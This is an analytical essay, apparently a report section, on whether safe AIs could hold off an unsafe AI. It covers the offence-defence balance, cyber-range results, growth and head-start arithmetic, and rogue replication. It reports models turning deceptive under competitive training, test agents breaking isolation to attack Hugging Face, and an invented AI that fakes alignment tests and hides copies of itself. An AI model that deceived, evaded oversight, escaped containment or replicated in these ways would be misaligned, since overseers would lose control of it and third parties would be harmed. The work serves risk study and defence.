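Competition may also make an honest AI dishonest before it loses to a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three kinds of contest and measured how the models' messages changed.

| Contest | Competitive gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
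| Winning an election | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attracting attention on social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes appeared even though El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The increases are relative to how the models behaved before, so even the largest one may be small in absolute terms. If 2 posts in 100 had contained disinformation, an increase of 188.6 per cent would bring that to about 6.

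The same training produced the gains and the deception, but that doesn't prove the deception caused the gains. The models may have learned to write livelier messages and to exaggerate at the same time. Training a second copy with a penalty for every false claim would show how much of the gain that copy could keep. If it kept most of the 6.3 per cent gain in sales, a seller would lose few sales by being honest. Even a small advantage from deception could matter, though, if developers repeatedly keep whichever version sells best.

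### From games to real conflict

The game Diplomacy is more like a war than a vending business is, because only one player can win. But its players expect lies, so they may discount promises that a government would take seriously. Payne (2026) came closer to real conflict in *Shall we play a game?*, which placed leading models in a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. In such a crisis, a lie may only have to work once, and the victim may not survive to punish it. Conflict between powerful AIs could be similar if the first successful attack is decisive. A reputation for keeping promises would matter much more if the conflict consisted of years of small clashes among many states and companies.

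Success in fooling Mistral-Small is also very weak evidence of how well lies would work between more capable systems. A stronger AI can tell more convincing lies, but it can also check claims against satellite images, financial records and its allies' reports.

War involves more kinds of deception than false promises. An honest AI can keep its plans secret, refuse to answer questions and attack without warning, all without lying. If its honesty also rules out decoys, feints and false signals on a network, its disadvantage is larger, and none of these experiments measured the extra disadvantage. Its makers could reduce the disadvantage by allowing it to deceive attackers but no one else. However, its allies would then need to be sure it would never come to see them as attackers.

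Researchers could isolate the effect of honesty by having two copies of the same model compete. They would train one never to make a false statement or break a promise, and give the other the same amount of training without that rule. They would first have the copies play games without messages, as o3 and Kimi-K2 did, to check that they were equally skilled. The copies would then play with messages, swapping sides between games. The researchers would have to check the honest copy's messages throughout, because models in El and Zou's experiment made false statements even when instructed to be truthful.

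The same two copies could then play under different conditions, meeting once under false names in some games and many times under their own names in others. Third parties could join as possible allies, sometimes with proof of which copy was honest. Measuring each side's share and the total would show whether the honest copy loses when the prize is fixed but wins when cooperation can increase it.

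This would take far more than four games. If honesty reduced a copy's chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent, researchers would need about 800 games to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. One solo year of Vending-Bench costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If a year in the Arena costs each player the same, 800 two-player games would cost roughly $170,000, which any large AI company could easily afford.

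## Does attack beat defence?

Safe AIs that own 99 per cent of the world's resources can still lose if protecting things costs far more than destroying them. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined this offence-defence balance as the ratio between what an attacker must invest to win and what the defender has invested. If it takes $3 million to beat an army that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 and favours the defender.

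Suppose an unsafe AI has $1 billion and safe AIs have $99 billion. If stopping each dollar of attack costs $3, the safe AIs need $3 billion, about 3 per cent of what they own. If it costs $200, they need $200 billion and lose. The number of targets matters too. If protecting one city takes $3 billion of defences that can't be moved, and the attacker can choose among 100 cities, the safe AIs need $300 billion to protect them all.

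### How the balance changes with scale

A fixed ratio can mislead, because the balance may change when both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show this with a simple model of an invasion in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for at most 1,000 soldiers from either side. Defenders have cover, so an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. With 2,000 soldiers, the defender puts 200 at each crossing. An attacker that also has 2,000 sends 1,000 to each of two crossings, loses 400 at each, and gets 1,200 across the border. If both armies have 5,000, the defender can put 500 at each crossing and no attackers get through.

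Software works in a similar way. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each at random. As long as neither has found them all, the attacker can expect to have this many zero-days:

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker has 9 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if both find all 100, it has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

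The same formula shows how much protection a 99-to-1 advantage in resources would give. Here the system has 10,000 flaws:

| Flaws the unsafe AI finds | Flaws the safe AIs find | Zero-days the unsafe AI can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 |
| 10 | 990 | 9 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 25 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1 |

The safe AIs always find 99 times as many flaws as the attacker, but this hardly helps until they have found most of the flaws, because the attacker may need only one.

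The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although every new program contains some, and that finding a flaw is the same as repairing it. Both assumptions favour the defender. But the model also ignores that two AIs searching the same program may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that automated searching could favour either side in the short run, but would favour defence in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced them.

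In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defence is sure to catch up if it can eventually cover every route and if full cover at any point stops the attack there. Missile defence probably can't meet the first condition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every missile. One missile in 25 gets through. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, 0.4 get through on average, but if it fires 1,000, 40 get through, even though the defender fires 2,000 interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a ship could ever put up a solid wall of interceptors, since they would get in one another's way. Defending drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn, so defence against drone swarms might eventually catch up.

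### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Defenders can't assume they will be able to defend against every new technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs might have been one, but they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from every home.

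Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out planned crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have many different motives. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. If one person in ten million is like this, there are about 800 of them. Probably at most one of the 800 could build a weapon that only one person in a thousand is able to build, but all of them could build a weapon that anybody can.

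Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Barak rejects it because he thinks the damage a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. In his post on Windows on Theory, he adds that lack of intelligence may not be what holds attackers back. He argues that in past surprise attacks, more intelligence would often have helped the defenders most. Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 might not have happened if the attackers had been better at predicting the consequences, since such attacks usually failed to advance their aims. Better prediction might deter attackers who have something to lose, but it would not deter an AI that expected to gain from the destruction.

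Part of the disagreement is about how much harm an attack must do to count as beating defence. Barak expects that wiping out humanity completely would remain extremely hard. Bostrom counts it as devastation if 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Both could be right, because safe AIs might prevent extinction but be unable to prevent an attack that killed one person in five.

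### Layers of defence

The single domain theorem of otto.barten and Martin implies that an attacker doesn't need an advantage everywhere if winning in biology or computer security alone is enough for a takeover. They speculatively estimate that attack currently has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security. They are unsure about persuasion and think the balance for physical attacks depends on the circumstances.

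One recommended defence is the "Swiss cheese" model, in which the holes in one layer lie over solid parts of the next. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers and each stops nine attempts in ten. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. But an AI that was free to make a thousand attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The layers may also fail together, for instance if they all rely on copies of one AI model with the same blind spot. And if another route has only one layer, the attacker will use that.

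otto.barten and Martin illustrate layered defence with an invented AI called LogiCore-7. It passes its alignment tests although it secretly wants more control, and then hides copies of itself in other computers. Security software notices unusual encrypted traffic, while a separate monitor notices that the AI is using too much computing power. People put the two warnings together and isolate it. The story shows how the layers should work, but its authors decided what the AI would overlook.

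They also describe a quicker attack by an AI that has found a way out of its developer's control and expects to be replaced within months. Such an AI might strike at once, even with poor odds, because waiting would mean certain defeat. This would leave less time for warnings, but the first attacks might then come from AIs too weak to win. Defenders could learn from those attacks before facing a stronger AI.

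### Building the defences early

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should speed up technologies that favour defence. He called this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the *d* can also mean "decentralised" or "democratic". It would include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether information is reliable. Buterin preferred defences that don't require putting anyone in charge, so his plan is an alternative to both a single guardian AI and unrestricted competition.

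Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety" proposes using AI for much of this work. AIs could search for flaws in software, watch for escaped AIs, develop quick tests for new diseases and do alignment research. He describes two feedback loops, one in which AIs help build more capable AIs and another in which they help people control those AIs. The plan works if the second keeps up with the first. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to greatly speed up safety work but can't yet overpower humanity, though he isn't sure it exists or would last long.

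*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* raises an objection from the study of war. It argues that technologies have no fixed balance of their own between attack and defence, and that peace depends more on statecraft than on invention. Defensive weapons can even make war more likely. A country that could shoot down any missiles fired in revenge would have less to fear from striking first, and its rivals might attack before it finished building its defences. But the post accepts that some defensive technologies are promising for AI and biology. Better ventilation, for example, threatens nobody. The objection also matters less against an AI that doesn't fear retaliation, because defences can't weaken deterrence where there is none.

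Herd raised a different problem in a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post. He thinks these defences would work against AI of about human ability but not against AI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. They would be a stopgap, giving "months to years of improved safety", though he thinks they might be crucial in that period.

Herd's reply is strongest when the attacker has a superintelligence and the defenders don't. If the safe AIs are just as intelligent, they can invent new defences too, although they may have to prepare for weapons nobody has seen yet. Some defences also don't depend on outthinking the attacker. If a mathematical proof shows that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, even a smarter attacker would have to target something the proof doesn't cover, such as the hardware or the person with the password.

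### AI attackers on test networks

Computer security is the domain with the most evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "ranges", which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small company with weak security. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range.

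| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

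The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also measured the length of the security tasks that models can do with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded both trends. Only six of the tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

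Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run they finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

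At that price, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000. Even if only 1 per cent of the attempts worked, each break-in would cost $16,800. But a network's owner could also pay $168 to have the same model look for a way in, and then fix any weaknesses it found. The test doesn't show whether attackers or owners would benefit more.

Nobody was defending these networks, and OpenAI's models ran without their usual safeguards. Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions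 recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, so attackers are already finding weak real networks.

### Finding and repairing flaws

The best public test of automated defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted, and tried to repair them without human help. Together they found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

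The systems failed to repair about a fifth of the planted flaws they found. Outside a competition, somebody also has to check that each repair doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of checking whether data has been altered. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. AI can speed up the search for flaws much more easily than it can get organisations such as hospitals to replace old equipment.

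Defenders may have to act faster. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't monitor or repair. They should also be able to isolate a compromised system and restore it while essential services keep running, because a defender that can recover quickly doesn't need to stop every attack.

Developers can help by giving defenders access to a powerful model before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber do this for approved users. *The Defenders Window*, a report by LRQA, which sells security services, calls their announcement a turning point. But the models can still refuse defenders' requests, and small organisations may not have the staff to act on what the models find.

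The advantage doesn't last long either. AISI found that on short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a leading closed model 4 months older. On ranges, it matched one about 7 months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if a 7-month gap holds, by about April 2027 anyone may be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy. Defenders would have until then to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit.

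### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest real case to an attack by an unsafe AI is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats it as proof that an AI can carry out a whole intrusion in the real world. OpenAI had been testing its agents' ability to attack computers, but Hugging Face was not supposed to be a target. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

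The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then moved to contain them. An AI that wanted to spread or hide would have had a week to do so between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery.

These agents don't seem to have had that goal, since METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how OpenAI's test was scored. They also belonged to a company that was willing to stop them, which nobody could count on with an AI running on stolen computers. Much of the known disruption came from OpenAI pausing its training, though Hugging Face also had to investigate the intrusion.

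The case is evidence that hundreds of AI agents can cooperate in an attack that their developer didn't intend and didn't notice in time. It is weaker evidence that attack beats defence, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and survived it. The agents were also among the most capable in the world, and Hugging Face's defenders weren't expecting them.

### Biology

There are reasons to think that releasing a disease is easier than protecting people from it. A disease spreads on its own, so the attacker's costs don't rise with the number of victims, while the defender has to pay for vaccines, tests and protective equipment for everyone at risk. An attacker can also prepare in secret and needs only one disease that works, but defenders may not know which vaccine to make until people are ill.

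Some defences, such as filtered air and good masks, work against many diseases, so people can put them in place before they know which virus is coming. Bostrom suggests making attacks harder by having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, biology would eventually favour defence if defences could cover every important route of infection. They left diseases to later research, and it isn't clear that anything short of wearing protective clothing all the time would cover every route.

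*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps amateurs. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

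So AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and later models may be more helpful. The trial also provides little evidence about an unsafe AI that could hire experts or run a laboratory, and none about how well the defences would work.

### How to find out who has the advantage

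In computer security, researchers could have one copy of a model attack a realistic network while another copy of the same model monitored the network, repaired it and removed intruders. They would vary both budgets and record how much the defender had to spend to stop the attack for each dollar the attacker spent. Then they would multiply both budgets by ten. If the attacker did worse, the contest would have reached the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where further investment favours defence. AISI plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges, which would make part of this experiment possible.

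Researchers can also estimate how many flaws are left. Suppose two independent searches of a program each find 200 flaws, and 40 of these are the same. Each search has found a fifth of the flaws the other found, which suggests that it has found about a fifth of all the flaws, and that there are about 1,000 in total. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same kinds of flaw. Repeating the estimate after each new model would show whether defenders are getting close to finding every flaw or new software is adding flaws faster than they can remove them.

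Nobody should settle the biological question by testing attacks, but researchers can measure the defences. They could compare infections in buildings with and without better air cleaning, and record how long after the first case of a natural outbreak most people can get a test and a vaccine. A larger version of the novice trial with current models would show whether the number of possible attackers is growing.

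An experiment on persuasion could have an AI try to talk volunteers into a harmless but bad decision, while half of them get advice from another AI. If the advice protected them even when the persuader was the stronger model, a safe AI could defend people without matching its rival. Military exercises could test whether a defending drone swarm can cover all the airspace around a target, by increasing the size of both swarms together and counting how many attackers still get through.

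## Can a head start or faster growth outweigh a larger share of resources?

A side with 1 per cent of the world's resources can overtake the side with the other 99 per cent if it grows faster for long enough. It needs about 6.6 more doublings than its rival, because doubling something 6.6 times makes it roughly a hundred times as large. If the smaller side doubles every *a* months, the larger one doubles every *b* months, and the smaller one needs *D* extra doublings, it draws level after

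*t* = *D* × *ab* / (*b* − *a*) months.

| Smaller side's share at the start | Extra doublings needed | If it doubles every 10 months and its rival every 12 | If it doubles every 3 months and its rival every 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 8 years | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 3.2 | 16 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 6.6 | 33 years | 6.6 years |
| One millionth | 19.9 | 100 years | 20 years |

If the smaller side doubles every 10 months and its rival every 12, the smaller side gains one doubling on its rival every five years. With doubling times of 3 and 4 months, it gains one every year.

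Few things can keep doubling every four months for 6.6 years. In that time, the larger side would grow about a million-fold, and its rival would have to grow nearly a hundred-million-fold to catch up. Software could conceivably improve that much, but it is hard to see how power stations and factories could. Once growth runs into a limit, the smaller side can gain only by buying or taking what the larger side has. The larger side also has years to notice what makes its rival grow faster and copy it, as Christiano's argument requires, unless the rival's advantage comes from something a safe AI refuses to do.

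### What a head start is worth

If two systems improve at the same steady rate, a six-month head start keeps the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, 2.8 times if it doubles every four months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Making up for a 99-to-1 disadvantage in resources takes a head start of 6.6 doublings, which is 6.6 years at the slowest of these rates and less than seven months at the fastest. This calculation assumes that a system twice as capable as its rival, with half the computers, is an even match for it, which nobody has shown.

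The factor by which the leader is ahead changes if percentage growth slows down or speeds up. Suppose each system starts from zero and gains the same amount of capability every month. A leader with a six-month head start is twice as capable as its rival a year after the leader starts, but only 5 per cent more capable after ten and a half years.

Now suppose that growth keeps accelerating, with capability inversely proportional to the time left before a date at which it would, in theory, become infinite. A leader six months ahead of its rival is 10 per cent more capable five years before its own date, twice as capable six months before, seven times as capable one month before, and about 90 times as capable two days before. Real capability would not become infinite, but a lead that hardly matters for years could become a decisive strategic advantage in the last few weeks.

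Acceleration may also favour the side with more resources. If growth depends on how many computers a project has as well as on how good its software is, owning more computers works like a head start. But the project has to be able to use them together. Ninety-nine companies that each own 1 per cent of the computers and keep their research secret would each progress about as fast as a rival with 1 per cent.

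### Skill and material

In an old forum discussion about unfriendly AI, one participant was sure he would lose an ordinary game of chess to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. But he was almost certain he could beat it, or an even stronger program, if he had a king and a rook and the computer had only a king. With so few pieces left, the computer would have no way to use its greater skill.

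Somebody replied with a different game. The board is 10,000 squares wide and the rules are too complex for any human to remember. You start with 80,000 pieces and Deep Blue starts with five. After five turns, you have 79,999 pieces to Deep Blue's 13, and you still feel confident. Deep Blue gained pieces by using moves that duplicate them, including one move you had never heard of. At that rate, it doubles its pieces every 3.6 turns and will catch up with you in about 46 more turns.

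The more skilled player wins the second game because it can create more pieces. An AI can do something similar by earning money, stealing it, or finding a way to run twice as many copies of itself on the same computers. But the analogy is misleading in two ways. Duplicating a chess piece uses no resources, whereas a new AI chip requires a factory, electricity and a seller willing to supply the buyer. The owner of the 80,000 pieces also plays without help, whereas in a contest between AIs, the safe side would have its own Deep Blue. If it also knew the duplicating moves, the safe side would have 160,000 pieces by the time its rival had ten.

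The analogy therefore best fits a contest where one side is much more skilled than the other. How likely that is depends on how far apart the leading AIs are.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has used it to track which model was the most capable at any time since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seventeen models led between the end of GPT-4's lead and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 took up 25 days, about half as long as that median lead.

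A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, so the company was ahead for 194 consecutive days. Epoch also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the increase is too small to be statistically reliable. Counting only reliable increases would make several leads moderately longer.

Other countries are further behind than rival companies are. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

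For an AI with no safeguards, the most useful comparison is between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked back for the last date when the best model of any kind then available was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

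Four months is probably too low. Edwards and Emberson counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of their statistical resamples, which is generous. The gap grew to six months when they required the open model to have the higher score. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

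Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. Epoch also can't score unreleased models, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones.

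The gap varies by subject. On a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, it is about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In computer security, AISI reported that it was 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. AISI had estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models can do was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months lets the best closed model do tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can.

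That estimate did not cover the newest leading models. AISI warned that it couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, set a record for open-weight models in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

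### Why the open-weight gap matters

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and often don't need to because the safeguards are so weak. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the testers met little resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when asked again. The developer also can't monitor copies on private computers, ban their users or withdraw the model. The best open-weight model is therefore roughly the best unguarded AI an outsider can get without building or stealing one.

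The gap doesn't apply to a reckless company that trains its own models, or to a leading model that escapes or is stolen. Someone who downloads an open model is usually behind in computing power as well as skill.

Lower prices make up for a little of that. A run with a fixed amount of text on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Claude run.

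Running a weaker model 71 times may achieve more than running a stronger one once if the attack occasionally succeeds by luck. But GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, and then stalled. Running more copies of a model won't help if it lacks the skill for the next step. The same limit applies to a safe side that tries to make up for inferior AI with more computers.

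### Would AI research by AI widen the gap?

Hanson expected leaked information to keep rivals close together, and today's followers do learn from leaders, partly by training their models on the leaders' output. If AIs did most of the research inside one company, less might leak out and the leader could increase its lead.

A software intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AIs improve their own algorithms and training data without needing more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that if AI comes to do all AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. If the leader made three years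 of progress in one year, a rival four months behind would trail by a year of progress at today's pace. If the leader made ten years of progress, the same rival would trail by more than three.

They also give an idea of what a very large explosion could produce. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a million-fold gain might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable. The leader would go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million well beyond that level. Even ignoring the difference in quality, that is 4,000 times as much thinking. A company with 1 per cent of the world's computers could then do 40 times as much thinking as everyone else combined, if the others had made no progress. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

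A head start counts for most if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, and resources count for most if the explosion also depends on chip design and production. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI improves software, and two slower ones in which AI designs better chips and builds more of them. An explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country. One that ran through the whole supply chain would spread power across many countries and industries, because no single company has all the factories.

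Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the software loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or computers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

(return to research) × (gain in research from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1.

They use 1 for the first term, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The second term must then be above 0.15, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. At that level, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds enough points to double research effort too, so the next doubling takes as long as the last, even though it is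 harder to find.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is a 9 per cent gain in productivity per point. Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when such tools had no clear benefit. At 9 per cent a point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about half, so progress would slow down unless the number of people and computers kept growing.

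The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only people's work, and AI research needs computers for experiments too. If people's work makes up a third of research effort, the true gain per point is closer to 3 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and recent models have probably helped more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, each would be worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

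An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power for that step to a thousandth, training still needs just over half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this short acceleration a growth spurt. They think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Breaking into a computer is also easy to check, unlike running a country, so a leader might pull far ahead in cyberattacks well before it did in anything else.

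They cite evidence that better algorithms help large developers more than small ones, so even a brilliant algorithm may be of little use to an AI without the computers to run it on. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models, but only 1.5 a year in small ones. After five years at those rates, a large developer would need about a hundredth of the computing power it started with, while a small one would still need about an eighth.

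### Growing from almost nothing

An unsafe AI could also start with no resources and acquire them. In 2024 METR analysed what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents escape human control, earn or steal money, rent or seize computers and run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people. The analysis concerned future systems, because the models of the time could not have done this.

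AISI later tested some of the skills involved. By 2025 the best models could complete many of the individual steps in controlled conditions, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably for a long time. They were also quickly getting better at working alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. The 2026 models that broke into AISI's networks worked alone for many hours. None of these tests shows that an AI could complete the whole sequence of steps while the computers' owners were trying to stop it.

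A rogue AI population that managed to replicate would still have to grow faster than everyone else to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months. At that rate, a population that started with a millionth of that power would have to keep doubling about every two months to match the rest of the world within five years. One that started with 1 per cent would have to double about every four months.

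The sums of money are also very unequal. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion. An AI that stole $1 billion a year and put it all into data centres would be spending about a seven-hundredth as much as those four companies. It would also have to hide the data centres, which is hard because large ones need a lot of electricity and many suppliers. A rogue population would therefore probably have to spread over many small rented or stolen machines, which work together more slowly.

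An unsafe AI doesn't need many resources to do harm. A few hundred agents were enough to attack Hugging Face, and a single laboratory might be enough to engineer a virus. The growth calculations apply to an unsafe AI that wants to outlast or outproduce everyone else. By those calculations, it is unlikely to succeed if it starts outside the large data centres.

### Starting inside the data centre

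The odds are very different for an AI that starts out on a company's own computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI had provided for a test, so they did not have to earn or steal any. A few companies own a large part of the world's AI computing power, and many copies of the same model may run on it. If that model turns out to be unsafe, the unsafe side immediately gains resources that everyone had counted as belonging to the safe side.

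Suppose four companies each own a quarter of the world's AI computers, and one of them loses control of its AI. The unsafe side now has 25 per cent of the computers. If its resources double every 3 months and the safe side's double every 4, it catches up in 19 months, compared with 20 years if it had started with a share of one millionth. The unsafe side may also have the best model in the world, in which case it would have both skill and resources, and neither would have to make up for a lack of the other.

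Concentration also makes such an AI easier to stop. Its owner knows where the buildings are and can cut off the power, provided the owner finds out sooner than OpenAI did in July 2026 and the AI hasn't already copied itself elsewhere. Spreading computers among many owners would limit how many an unsafe AI could gain from one failure, but it would also give the authorities more places to watch.

### What to measure

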